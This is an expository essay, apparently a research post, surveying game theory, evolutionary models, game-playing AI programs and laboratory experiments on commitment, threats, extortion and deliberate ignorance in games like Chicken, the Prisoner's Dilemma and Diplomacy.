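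Mohlin deducted nothing from players' payoffs for reasoning, and noted that a deduction would strengthen the case for lower levels. In this example, even a tiny deduction would make the level-2 players die out. A population with 40 percent at level 0 and 60 percent at level 1 also has 20 percent Hawks, and everyone in it averages 0.8. A level-2 player would get 0.8 minus the deduction for the extra thinking.

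Deeper reasoners do take over in what Mohlin calls "Machiavellian" games, where the best response to any move is a more devious one. His example is two chimpanzees, Belle, who knew where food was hidden, and Rock, a dominant male who kept taking it from her. She began sitting on the food until he left, so he learned to search where she sat. She then sat farther and farther away. When the experimenters hid an extra piece nearby, she led him to it and ran for the main pile while he was busy.

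In the Traveler's Dilemma, a game of this kind, two players each name a whole number from 2 to 200. If the numbers differ, both get the lower number, but the player who named it gets 2 more and the other gets 2 less. Each therefore wants to name a number just below the other's. When players can't tell how deeply their opponents reason, the only ones who survive are those who reason deeply enough to reach the equilibrium, in which both name 2.

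This can change if deeper reasoners can recognize shallower ones. Mohlin assumed that two players at the same level also recognize each other and play the equilibrium, so they get 2 each. Against a level-2 player, a level-1 player names 196. The level-2 player recognizes her, names 195 and gets 197, leaving her with 193. Another level-2 player in her place would have got only 2. If these are the only two levels, the population settles at about half of each. Mohlin attributes the survival of shallower players to a "commitment advantage". They can be relied on to name a high number, so a clever opponent does best by going only slightly lower.

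In *The Evolution of Strategic Sophistication*, Robalino and Robson (2016) found a clearer advantage for understanding other players. In their model, players move in turn, and new possible outcomes keep appearing. Naive players treat every new situation as unrelated to earlier ones and learn by trial and error. Sophisticated players use others' past choices to infer what they like, and from that predict what they will do in new situations.

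Robalino and Robson illustrate the difference with a vervet monkey that is losing a skirmish and gives the alarm call for a leopard, which makes everyone run away. The monkey may understand that the others fear leopards, or it may have once made the call by accident and found that it worked.

Robalino and Robson proved that sophisticated players take over if new outcomes appear at an intermediate rate, even if sophistication slightly lowers their payoffs. If outcomes appear too fast, nobody has time to learn what others like, and if they appear slowly enough, naive players can learn each situation separately. The proof relies on players meeting at random in large populations. Robalino and Robson note that a player who was the only one in her role might choose against her own preferences to mislead the others. Their result therefore shows that knowing what others want is an advantage when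 nobody has a reason to hide it or build a reputation.

### The Red King effect

Evolving slowly can give even a mindless species an advantage like that of commitment. Predators usually have to evolve quickly to keep up with their prey, which biologists call the Red Queen effect. But Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003), in *The Red King effect*, found that when two species benefit from each other, the one that evolves more slowly is likely to get the larger share of the benefits.

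*The Red Queen and King in finite populations* (Veller, Hayward and colleagues, 2017) describes the model with a payoff table. In the version below, each member of a species either insists on the larger share or gives way, and the slower species' payoff is listed first.

| | Faster species gives way | Faster species insists |
|---|---|---|
| Slower species gives way | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 2 |
| Slower species insists | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

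The payoffs have the same order as in Chicken. Insisting is better than giving way only if less than a third of the other species insists. Suppose half of each species insists at first. Giving way is then better, so it becomes more common in both species. The share that insists falls below one-third in the faster-evolving species first. From then on, members of the slower species do better by insisting, while members of the faster species still do better by giving way. The slower species ends up with a payoff of 2 and the faster species with 1.

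In the extreme case, one species hardly evolves and the other adapts to it. The slow species gets the larger share if more than a third of its members insist at the start, which happens two-thirds of the time if every starting proportion is equally likely. With the payoffs used earlier for Chicken, it would get the larger share 90 percent of the time, because insisting stops being worthwhile once a tenth of the other species insists. The slow species has the leader's advantage even though none of its members has decided to lead. Bergstrom and Lachmann say that slow evolution "ties the hands" of a species and lets it commit to threats.

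The effect depends on the payoffs. Suppose two members who both give way get only 0.5 each instead of 1.5. Insisting is then better until 60 percent of the other species insists. If half of each species insists at the start, insisting becomes more common in both. The faster species passes 60 percent first, and the slower one then does better by giving way.

Whether faster or slower evolution helps also depends on the time span. Veller and colleagues studied finite populations in which rare mutations can move the species from one arrangement to the other. In the long run, generation length made no difference. With payoffs like those in the table, the species under stronger natural selection did better, although stronger selection makes it evolve faster. Weaker selection helped in the long run only when giving way together had a lower payoff. *Mutualism and evolutionary multiplayer games* (2013)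 reports that faster evolution may be better when more than two individuals interact, even if slower evolution is better in pairs.

Veller and colleagues found no such advantage for slow evolution between hosts and parasites, whose contest they modeled as a version of matching pennies. Faster evolution of any kind helped. Like foresight, speed thus helps in matching pennies but can hurt in Chicken.

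### Axelrod's tournaments

In the models above, the modelers chose the strategies. The political scientist Robert Axelrod instead invited experts to submit computer programs for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and had every program play every other. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* explains that a tournament was useful because there are far too many possible strategies to calculate which one does best against all opponents.

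The winner was Tit for Tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. It was the shortest program in the tournament, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, who had studied Chicken in the laboratory. Axelrod published the results and then held a second, larger tournament, which Tit for Tat also won.

Tit for Tat can't outscore its opponent in a match, because it never defects more often than the opponent does. It won overall by getting good results for both players in most of its matches, while programs built to outscore their opponents often ended up in long runs of retaliation. Suppose Tit for Tat meets a program that plays the same way but sometimes adds an extra defection. After the first one, the two take turns defecting, and each averages 2.5 per round instead of the 3 they would get by cooperating. If the program adds another defection when Tit for Tat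 is retaliating, both defect and get 1 per round until the match ends or one of them breaks the pattern.

A more sophisticated entry, called Downing, estimated how its opponent responded to cooperation and defection, and chose its moves accordingly. But its starting assumption was that the opponent wouldn't respond to its moves at all. Defecting is the correct choice against such an opponent, so Downing defected in the first two rounds and provoked retaliation from programs that would otherwise have cooperated.

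These results don't show that simple programs are better in general, because Tit for Tat's success depended on which other programs entered. It also does badly if players make mistakes. When two copies of it play each other, one accidental defection starts a series of alternating retaliations. Later champions could recover from such mistakes. Generous Tit for Tat sometimes cooperates after a defection, and "win-stay, lose-shift" repeats its last move if the result was good and otherwise changes it.

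Whether retaliation benefits the player who retaliates also depends on the payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who retaliates against a constant defector gets 1 point per round instead of 0. In Chicken, Tit for Tat would crash in every round after the first against a driver who never swerves, scoring 9 points less each time than if it had swerved.

### Extortion

For about three decades, the tournaments seemed to favor simple, fair programs. Then *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) showed that a player can force an unequal division on an opponent who only tries to raise his own score. The writer William Poundstone concluded from this result that "cleverness and unfairness triumph after all".

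In one example, the extortionist wants her gain over the mutual-defection payoff of 1 to be three times her opponent's. She only has to remember the previous round.

| Previous round | Chance that she cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only she cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only he cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

Suppose he always cooperates. In the long run she cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 and defects in the other 4. He gets 3 when she cooperates and nothing when she defects, averaging 21/11, or about 1.91. She gets 3 when she cooperates and 5 when she defects, averaging 41/11, or about 3.73. Compared with the 1 point each would get per round from mutual defection, she gains 2.73 and he gains 0.91, a third as much. The ratio stays the same if he cooperates less.

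| How often he cooperates | Her average | His average |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 1 |
| Half the time, at random | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| Always | 3.73 | 1.91 |

Press and Dyson proved that a long memory gives no advantage against a player who remembers only one round, because some strategy with a short memory would get the same scores.

When a player uses an extortion strategy, an opponent who adapts by making small changes that raise his own score will move toward full cooperation, which gives her the most she can get. In Press and Dyson's many computer simulations with the usual Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, he ended up cooperating fully every time, though they didn't prove that this always happens. If mutual defection scores almost as high as mutual cooperation, his first steps toward cooperation may lower his score.

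An opponent who recognizes what she is doing may refuse to cooperate, hoping that she will settle for less. With the numbers above, he gets about 0.91 less per round by refusing than by giving in. If she then switches to full cooperation, he gets 3 per round, about 1.09 more than by giving in. Refusing for 60 rounds therefore leaves him better off if more than 50 rounds of full cooperation follow. But if she has fixed her strategy and, as Press and Dyson put it, "gone to lunch", recognizing what she is doing doesn't help him, and refusing only hurts them both.

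Extortionists do badly against each other because two of them soon reach mutual defection and never leave it, so each gets 1 per round. More cooperative players can therefore easily take over a population of extortionists. *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) reports that earlier theoretical work found that extortionists need to be stubborn or to change their strategies more slowly than their opponents, much like the slower species in the Red King effect.

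Hilbe and colleagues also tested extortion on people. They had 60 students in Germany each play 60 rounds against a computer program, without telling them what kind of opponent they faced or how long the game would last. Half faced extortionate programs, and the others faced generous ones, which rewarded cooperation to a similar extent but were not designed to outscore the student.

The extortionate programs earned more than the people they played against, but the generous programs earned over 18 percent more than the extortionate ones. People cooperated in 34 percent of rounds against the extortionate programs and 68 percent against the generous ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of the people facing extortionate programs never cooperated. Against the more extortionate program, a person who cooperated 10 percentage points less often earned about 1.1 cents less per round and reduced the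 program's earnings by 2.9 cents.

The students may have refused because they cared about fairness, as more than half of the participants said equality had affected their decisions. They are less likely to have failed to learn that cooperation paid, because others learned to cooperate with generous programs that were just as complicated. Either way, they could not make the program change its strategy, so refusing cost them money and gained them nothing in the game.

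In a later experiment, reported in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, extortionate programs earned more than generous ones when the games were long enough and people knew they were playing a computer. People eventually cooperated about as much with the extortionate programs as with the generous ones. This would be expected if people refuse to cooperate partly to influence the other player, but they also had more time to learn, which may explain some of the difference from the earlier experiment.

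People who try extortion themselves have had mixed results. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, some participants had more power than the people they played with. Those who used it to extort averaged 27.1 cents, and those who did not averaged 22.1. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people often tried to get more than their opponents, but succeeded only in games where extortion was part of a Nash equilibrium. In the other games, cooperation broke down.

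## Game-playing programs: chess and Go compared with Diplomacy and Chicken

The tournament programs followed rules that people wrote. The strongest chess and Go programs learn their own strategies, and people who worry about advanced AI often cite them to show what happens when a smarter player meets a less intelligent one. A commenter on the online forum LessWrong, replying to the post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, objected that chess and Go are two-player zero-sum games, while most real interactions are better modeled as repeated games that are not zero-sum. The commenter gave the example of Chicken, where a player can beat a rational opponent by visibly committing to go straight. In the commenter's view, "stupid can beat smart" because following a fixed policy takes less thought than weighing every option.

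The post raised a similar doubt about animals. Humans dominate chimpanzees, but chimpanzees don't dominate leopards, which often kill them. Several readers replied that humans owe their power less to individual intelligence than to knowledge accumulated over generations.

The commenter didn't try to count how many real interactions resemble Chicken. But experiments with programs can show whether the methods that work in chess also work in mixed-motive games, and whether a program that sticks to its strategy beats one that adapts.

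### Why self-play works in chess and Go

In self-play, a program learns by playing against copies of itself and gradually favoring the moves that lead to wins. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi this way, starting with only the rules, and by 2018 it had beaten the strongest earlier programs in all three.

A chess or Go program can train well enough against copies of itself because of the minimax theorem. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that sound self-play methods for two-player zero-sum games approach an equilibrium strategy. More computing power therefore brings the program closer to a strategy that is safe against any opponent.

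In Chicken, self-play can produce a strategy that works only against copies. Suppose a program trains with one copy always driving from the north and the other from the south. It may learn that the northern driver goes straight and the southern driver swerves, or the reverse, and both are equilibria. If two companies' programs have learned opposite rules, they will crash when each drives from the side where it learned to go straight, and both will swerve when they change places. They average −5, and more self-play won't help, because neither meets the other in training.

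### Chess at a handicap

Skill isn't always enough to win, even in chess. An amateur rated about 1200 in fast online games found that Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, could not reliably beat him when it started without its queen.

Part of the reason is that Stockfish chooses its moves on the assumption that the opponent will make the best replies. Against such replies, a player who is a queen down will probably lose whatever they do, so Stockfish does not favor moves that would confuse a person. Human experts who give a weaker player a handicap do look for such moves. They avoid exchanging pieces and complicate the position so that the opponent is more likely to make mistakes.

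LeelaQueenOdds, a version of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, trained to start without its queen by playing against a model of strong but fallible humans. In March 2025, the grandmaster Larry Kaufman estimated the rating a person needs on the website Lichess to break even with Leela's handicap versions when each side has about five minutes.

| What Leela gives up | Rating a person needs to break even |
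|---|---|
| Queen | 2550 |
| Rook | 3050 |
| Knight | 3200 |

Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-rated player, was at 3131 on this scale, so Kaufman expected even him to lose a match in which Leela gave up a knight. These are one expert's estimates, and people make fewer mistakes when they have more time. Still, the estimates suggest that the amateur's result depended heavily on which engine he played.

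Leela got better at predicting how people go wrong, but a move that sets a trap may be a poor one against an opponent who sees it. A strong enough program doesn't need to know anything about its opponent to play chess well between equal sides, but it does in games where players need each other's help.

### Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centers on a map of Europe. All players write down their orders and reveal them at the same time. A unit can support another player's attack, and players can rarely advance far without such help. In the "no-press" version, players can't send messages, so they have to signal their intentions through their moves.

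Diplomacy is zero-sum because its seven players' scores always add up to the same total. But two players can gain together at the expense of the other five, so the relationship between any two players is mixed-motive. The minimax theorem covers only two-player games, so it doesn't give any of the seven a strategy that is safe against everyone.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained a program called DORA entirely by self-play. They first tested it on a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria. Against top human players, it averaged 78 percent of the points after a correction for luck. It won all 13 of its games as Austria and most of its games as France, the harder side.

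Even there, DORA had only approximated an equilibrium, which left weaknesses an opponent could exploit. The best human players could not exploit them, but the researchers trained another program to do so, and it won about 90 percent of its games against DORA.

They then trained DORA on the seven-player game and had it play alone against six copies of another program, such as DipNet, which imitates human players, or SearchBot, which adds a search for better moves to a model of human play. A player exactly as good as the other six should score one-seventh, or 14.3 percent.

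| One player | Six opponents | The one player's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | DipNet | 22.8% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a second training run | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA did worse than an equal player would among six SearchBots, but SearchBot did far worse among six DORAs. This looks more like a group with shared habits beating an outsider than a weaker player beating a stronger one. The last two rows support this explanation because the programs in them learned by the same method and differed only in the random numbers used in training. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that an order to support an attack helps only if it exactly matches the attack. Two allies may have several equally good ways to divide the work, and a player who has learned a different way from the others is little use as an ally.

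In the 2022 study, Bakhtin and colleagues kept self-play but started with a model that imitates human players. During training, each simulated player tries to maximize its expected score minus λ times a measure of how far its play departs from that model's. The larger λ is, the more the player acts like a person instead of simply maximizing its score. The program treats the other players as a mixture of types with different values of λ, but uses a small λ for its own moves. This lets it learn to play well among people without assuming that they will all play as well as it does.

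Two versions of the program, Diplodocus, played in a Diplomacy tournament with 62 people. Each of the 200 games had one program and six people, who knew that one player was a program but not which one. Two other programs, DORA and BRBot, took part for comparison. BRBot had learned roughly the best response to the imitation of human play.

| Program | Average score | Rank among 43 players with at least five games |
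|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% | 32 |

Each program played only 50 games, and the margins of error are 3 or 4 percentage points, so the results don't prove that Diplodocus is better than the best people or than BRBot. Its lead over DORA is much clearer. Three expert players also reviewed the games without knowing which program was which. All three picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest program, and a version of Diplodocus as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

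Starting from human play was not enough by itself. A program that began with the imitation model but then trained by ordinary self-play scored 15 percent against a mixed group of programs, compared with 28 and 29 percent for the two versions of Diplodocus. With more self-play, both this program and DORA drifted away from human play and became worse at predicting people. Meta, where most of these researchers worked, later built Cicero, which plays the full game and negotiates with people in writing.

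These results support the comment's point that success in chess doesn't automatically carry over to games with allies, but they don't show that less capable players win such games. The researchers solved DORA's problem by giving a capable program better knowledge of the people it played with, and the program then outperformed almost all of them.

### Bully

Diplomacy players can punish a stubborn opponent by allying against him. Two-player Chicken allows no such alliances, and a program called Bully beats more adaptable programs at it by not responding to their moves.

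*Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games* (Littman and Stone, 2002) presents Bully, a strategy that finds the single move that would be best for a leader and plays it in every round. In Chicken, Bully always goes straight.

They matched it with programs that use Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of how much each move earns and usually picks the move with the highest. Ten percent of the time, these programs chose at random to find out whether another move had become better. Each player got 3 if both swerved and 1 if they crashed. If only one swerved, it got 1.5 and the other got 3.5. A match lasted 30,000 rounds, and Littman and Stone averaged the scores over the last 5,000.

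Bully averaged about 3.37, which is what it would get if the learner had settled on swerving and went straight only in the one round in 20 when it randomly chose to. The learner would then average about 1.48. Learning had worked as intended, since no strategy can average more than 1.5 against a driver who always goes straight. Two learners with no memory of earlier rounds averaged about 2.45 against each other, with large differences between matches. Usually one of them ended up yielding, and which one did was random.

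Littman and Stone concluded that Chicken gives players an "incentive to act stupid". If both players realize this, each will try to put off learning for as long as possible and let the other adapt, which is another game of Chicken. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, makes the related point that people who deploy AI systems are themselves playing a game when they choose a learning program, and that a program that learns well may be the wrong choice if the other side can anticipate it.

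The table below gives Littman and Stone's results for this game. The learner in the table remembers its own last move, which helped two such learners cooperate most of the time.

| | Second owner deploys a learner | Second owner deploys Bully |
|---|---|---|
| First owner deploys a learner | 2.9, 2.9 | 1.5, 3.4 |
| First owner deploys Bully | 3.4, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

The payoffs have the same order as in Chicken. Each owner wants to deploy Bully only if the other deploys a learner. In the equilibrium where both owners randomize, each deploys Bully slightly more than half the time and averages about 2.1, compared with 2.9 if both deployed learners.

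Crashes were mild in this experiment: a driver who crashed scored only half a point less than one who yielded. When crashes are more serious, a learner that sometimes goes straight at random is riskier to exploit. With the payoffs used earlier, in which a driver loses 10 points in a crash, Bully would average 0.45 against a learner that goes straight one time in 20. If a crash took away more than 19 points, Bully would average less than zero against the same learner, which is worse than if both always swerved. These averages exclude crashes that happen before the learner has learned to yield.

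Littman and Stone also tested a program called Godfather, a generalization of Tit for Tat. Godfather picks an outcome that gives both players more than their security levels and plays its part in that outcome. If the opponent doesn't play its own part, Godfather uses the next round to hold the opponent to its security level. In Chicken, Godfather swerves as long as the opponent does and otherwise goes straight, even at the risk of a crash. Against a learner that remembered its last move, Godfather averaged 2.95, close to the 3 points for both swerving. This is less than Bully's 3.37, but two copies of Godfather will keep swerving, while two Bullies crash in every round.

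A threat like Godfather's works only if the opponent can learn from it. In another game, both players did best by cooperating but could get stuck defecting. Godfather averaged 2.8 with the learner that remembered its own last move and 1.4 with the one that had no memory, which couldn't connect the punishment with what it had done. Littman and Stone noted that a player can sometimes benefit by convincing others that it is not smart enough to be worth threatening, but in this game the learner with no memory also missed out on cooperation.

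*Learning to compete, coordinate, and cooperate in repeated games using reinforcement learning* (Crandall and Goodrich, 2010) found that most leading learning programs of the time did badly in some important repeated games because they could not make profitable compromises. Crandall and Goodrich designed a program, M-Qubed, to balance playing the best response, limiting its losses, and taking calculated risks to earn more than a best response would.

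### Programs that anticipate each other's learning

A Q-learner treats its opponent as part of the environment, and Bully exploits this. A more sophisticated learner could recognize that its opponent is also learning and choose moves partly to influence what it learns. Researchers call this "opponent shaping".

The first program to do this explicitly was LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), which Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018. *COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) explains that a LOLA program calculates its opponent's next change of strategy and adjusts its own strategy to do well after that change. LOLA was one of the first general learning methods to discover Tit for Tat in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where simpler learners usually end up defecting.

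In Chicken, the same foresight can make both programs more aggressive. Suppose each currently goes straight half the time, and each loses 10 points in a crash. Going straight then averages −4.5 points and swerving averages −0.5, so an ordinary learner would go straight less often. But suppose a LOLA program calculates that after the opponent's next adjustment, the opponent will go straight only one time in ten, at which point going straight and swerving give the program the same average score. Suppose it also calculates that each percentage point it adds to its own chance of going straight will lower the opponent's chance by a further percentage point. The program then goes straight more often, because it loses nothing directly by doing so and gains 0.06 points for each percentage point by which it lowers the opponent's chance. If the opponent is also a LOLA program, it makes the same calculation.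 Each predicts that the other will back down, neither does, and eventually they crash every time.

Each program mistakenly models the other as an ordinary learner, which adapts to its opponent but doesn't try to shape it in return. Researchers call this "arrogant" behavior. Willi and colleagues tried to correct it with a program called COLA, which searches for a pair of learning rules that correctly predict each other. They tested several programs in a version of Chicken where players lose 100 points if they crash. Each program played a copy of itself and modeled its opponent as a fast learner.

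| Program | What it does | Result in Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA, original version | Treats the opponent as an ordinary learner and approximates the effect of its next step | Crashes |
| SOS | Corrects LOLA to make its learning more stable | Crashes |
| LOLA, exact version | Makes the same assumption as LOLA but calculates the effect exactly | Swerves |
| Higher-order LOLA | Assumes that the opponent also looks ahead, for several levels | Swerves |
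| COLA | Uses learning rules that predict each other correctly | Swerves |

The exact version of LOLA models its opponent just as inaccurately as the original, yet it swerves. The inaccurate model therefore can't fully explain the crashes, and seemingly minor details of the calculation matter too. Willi and colleagues also proved that making the programs' predictions consistent doesn't remove all the arrogance.

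All these programs had far better information than a human driver, including the opponent's payoffs and direct access to the numbers that determined its strategy. Two of the methods still led to the worst outcome for both players, because each program used this information to pressure the other instead of to avoid a crash.

*The Danger Of Arrogance* (2024) offers a more general explanation. If both players choose the move that would be best for a leader, each expects the other to follow. In some games this works, because the two leaders' moves are best responses to each other. In Chicken both players go straight and crash, which the paper calls the "Chicken Catastrophe". We should therefore expect programs that approximate a leader's strategy to crash against copies of themselves. The paper proposes a broader kind of strategy that can find an equilibrium in such games.

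More recent methods need less detailed knowledge of the opponent. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes Advantage Alignment, a method published in 2025 that works with more than two players and when players can't see everything. Programs normally learn to repeat actions that turned out better for them than expected. Advantage Alignment also takes into account whether an action was good for the other players. If a program's own recent results have been better than expected, it becomes more likely to repeat actions that helped the others, and if they have been worse, actions that hurt them. This resembles reciprocity, though the program doesn't need to start with a rule like Tit for Tat.

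Opponent shaping can also produce a more successful bully. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) reports that language models trained to influence how an opponent learns outscored that opponent in repeated versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, matching pennies and Chicken. The advantage came from learning how to use the extra information the shaper received, since giving a model that information alone was not enough to produce the result.

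### What a smarter player can do about a stubborn one

Bully, a simple program, beat a more adaptable one in Chicken, but successful stubbornness still takes some reasoning. Littman and Stone had to work out which move Bully should stick to, and in some of their other games its best choice was to cooperate. This calculation is trivial in a game with two moves. In Diplomacy, a player may have more than 10²⁰ possible actions on a single turn, and a program that picked one without much thought and stuck to it would have little to offer other players or threaten them with.

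Chicken is also too small a game for extra reasoning to help. The same is true of tic-tac-toe, where a careful player can draw against any opponent, however intelligent. Real conflicts usually offer more than two moves, so a smarter player may find one that isn't in the payoff table.

For example, if she foresees that a driver without a steering wheel is coming, and loses nothing by staying at home, she can avoid the game and get 0 instead of −1. Her foresight then gains her a point, even though he knows about it. But if the drivers are competing for something on the road, such as territory, staying at home amounts to swerving.

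She may also be able to change the payoffs. Suppose she builds a car so strong that she loses only half a point in a crash, while he still loses 10. Going straight is now better for her whatever he does. If he goes straight, she gets −0.5 instead of −1, and if he swerves, she gets 1 instead of 0. If he knows this and still has his steering wheel, he should swerve. If he has already thrown it out, he loses 10 points. Being smart doesn't help her in the original game, but it may help her build the car. Comparisons between people and AI systems that use a table of fixed payoffs leave out any advantage that comes from inventing things.

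The commenter noted that many people expect advanced AI systems to seek power in order to have more options, not to give options up. A player can do both, by gathering many options and then discarding some when a particular opponent is watching, provided she has a reliable way to bind herself. If she had never gathered those options, she couldn't fall back on them when stubbornness turned out to be a mistake.

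She can use the same ability to commit first. But in the earlier example, where commitments could fail, greater skill no longer decided the outcome once the opponent's attempts to commit succeeded too often for her to ignore.

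## Experiments with people on threats, commitment and deliberate ignorance

A laboratory experiment can separate the effect of what players can do or know from the effect of how clever they are. The experimenter gives some players a threat, a way to commit or a piece of information, withholds it from others, and compares what they earn. In several of the experiments below, people's behavior moved closer to game theory's predictions with practice. Most learned to lead when they could and to refuse information that would have hurt them. But some gave up money rather than yield to a greedy demand.

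### The trucking game

In 1960 the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Robert Krauss published an experiment in which two players each ran a trucking company, Acme or Bolt, and earned more the faster they made their deliveries. The quickest route for both included a one-lane road, which they entered from opposite ends. If they met in the middle, neither could get through until one backed up. As in Chicken, each player wanted the other to give way. But a standoff in this game cost a little more with every second, so the players could change their minds before it became expensive.

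In some pairs neither player had a gate, in others only the player running Acme had one, and in others both players did. According to Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, if the other truck tried to use the main road, a player could close her gate, force the truck to back up, and then reopen the gate and drive through.

Players without gates soon learned to share the road, and on average each made a profit. Gates led to conflict and lower profits. *The Face of Bargaining* reports that players found it hardest to agree when both could make threats, somewhat easier when only one could, and that they maximized their payoffs only when neither could. According to PsyBlog's *Negotiation In Psychology* (2023), when only one player had a gate, that player earned more than the other, and both earned more than players who each had a gate.

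The gate therefore helped its owner do better than her opponent, but she would probably have earned more if neither of them could have made threats. A player whose opponent had a gate was also better off without one, even though having one would have let her retaliate.

In 1962 Deutsch and Krauss repeated the experiment with headphones so that players could talk. PsyBlog reports that this made no significant difference to their earnings, and that their earnings were unrelated to how much they said. According to Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, players in studies of the trucking game generally used their messages to make threats.

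It is not clear how far these results generalize. In some later studies, bargainers who could make threats earned less, while in others they used threats to signal and coordinate, and earned more. The gate is also an unusual kind of threat. In the first experiment the players couldn't talk, so an owner who closed her gate couldn't tell the other player what to do to get it opened. Closing it didn't bind her either, because she could reopen it whenever she liked. That gave the other player a reason to wait, and both lost money while he waited. Deutsch and Lewicki (1970), in *"Locking-in" effects during a game of Chicken*, later studied players who could lock themselves into a course, which is closer to throwing out the steering wheel.

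### Messages before Chicken

A message is weaker than a binding commitment because the sender can still act against it. In *Cooperation in Intergroup, N-Person and Two-Person Games of Chicken*, people played Chicken repeatedly and could signal before each round whether they intended to cooperate. Some played in pairs, some in fours, and some in teams that competed with each other. The teams cooperated considerably less than the pairs or the fours. Coordinating was as difficult for four individuals as for the teams, so the researchers attributed most of the difference to the strategic structure of competition between groups rather than to the number of people.

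In *Between-Group Communication and Conflict Resolution in Assurance and Chicken Games*, Bornstein and Gilula had two teams of three each discuss the game privately, talk face to face with the other team, and then talk privately again. Each member then decided individually whether to contribute to the team's effort against the other side. In the assurance game, where a team's only reason to compete is fear that the other team will, every group reached the outcome that was best for both sides.

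In Chicken, a team's reason to compete is greed, which should make promises less useful than in the assurance game. A team that believes the other side's promise to hold back will want to do the same in the assurance game, but will want to take advantage of it in Chicken.

### Commitments that the follower may misread

Bagwell argued that a leader can lose the advantage of moving first if there is even a small chance that the follower misreads the leader's move. In *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, the economists Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller tested this with students in Berlin. The payoffs below are in German marks, with the leader's first.

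| | Follower plays left | Follower plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays left | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| Leader plays right | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

The leader is better off playing right whatever the follower does. If the follower could not see his move, both would therefore play right and he would get 3.20. If she sees him play left, her best response is left, and he gets 4.80.

In a working paper from 1998, Huck and Müller report on three versions of the game, each with 20 leaders and 20 followers. Each player played five rounds, against a new opponent each time. In one version the follower saw the leader's move. In the other two she saw a report of it, which was wrong 1 percent of the time in one version and 10 percent in the other. The leader wrote his move on a sticker and hid it inside an envelope, then drew a numbered chip that determined whether the experimenters wrote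 the true move or the false one on the outside. Another 22 students played ten rounds of the version with 10 percent errors.

| Chance of a false report | Leaders who played left in the first round | Leaders who played left in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 1% | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 10%, five rounds | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 10%, ten rounds | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

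In the first round, the results with 10 percent errors somewhat resembled Bagwell's prediction, since most leaders did not try to lead. But the followers did not reason as his theory requires, and played left in 196 of the 212 cases where they received a report of left. Leaders learned that followers trusted the reports, and more of them began to play left. The final version of *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (2000) covers four variants of the game and also finds no support for Bagwell's prediction among experienced players.

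Leaders whose moves were perfectly visible did not improve with practice. Huck and Müller suspected that these leaders were bored. An earlier follower's refusal to go along could explain only three of the 23 times they played right.

Followers saw a leader play left 77 times and refused to go along 8 times, answering with right. Each refusal cost the follower 1.60 marks and the leader 3.20. One follower refused whenever she could from the second round on. At that rate of refusal, leaders who played left still averaged about 4.47 marks, well above the 3.20 they would have got if both had played right. The same rate would be much more damaging in Chicken. With the payoffs used earlier, a driver who commits to going straight would average −0.14, slightly less than in the random equilibrium. However, people might refuse less often if they lost 9 points by doing so.

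### Refusing to see a demand

Schelling's motorist avoids looking at the policeman so that he won't have to obey him. Poulsen and Roos tested whether people see the value of this tactic in *Do People Make Strategic Moves?* (2009). Two players divided 100 points, worth about $3.60. One player demanded a number of points, then the other did. If the demands totaled 100 or less, both players got what they demanded. Otherwise they got nothing.

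A man who knows that the woman will see his demand can ask for 99 and leave her with 1, just as the human in the earlier game wrote 9 and left the agent $1. If he knows that she won't see it, they are in effect choosing at the same time, and an even split is the obvious solution. She should refuse to look, but only if he learns this before he makes his demand.

Poulsen and Roos had 254 people at the University of Copenhagen play 15 rounds each, with a randomly chosen partner in every round. In one version, with 72 people, the man learned before making his demand whether the woman would look at it. In another, with 44 people, she also chose before he made his demand, but he learned her choice only after the round. In a third, with 64 people, she decided whether to look after he had made his demand. The remaining 74 people played a version in which she always saw his demand.

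When the man knew in advance whether the woman had chosen to look, fewer than 40 percent of players on the women's side refused to look in the first round, but more than 85 percent did toward the end. The average across rounds was 71 percent. Only 18 percent refused when he could not know her choice, and 11 percent when she decided after his demand. The table shows the average number of points they earned.

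| | He earned | She earned |
|---|---|---|
| She refused to look, and he knew | 46.1 | 46.3 |
| She looked, and he knew | 45.9 | 31.2 |
| She refused to look, and he didn't know | 23.8 | 21.4 |
| She looked, and he didn't know | 46.6 | 33.7 |
| She had no choice but to see | 48.9 | 34.6 |

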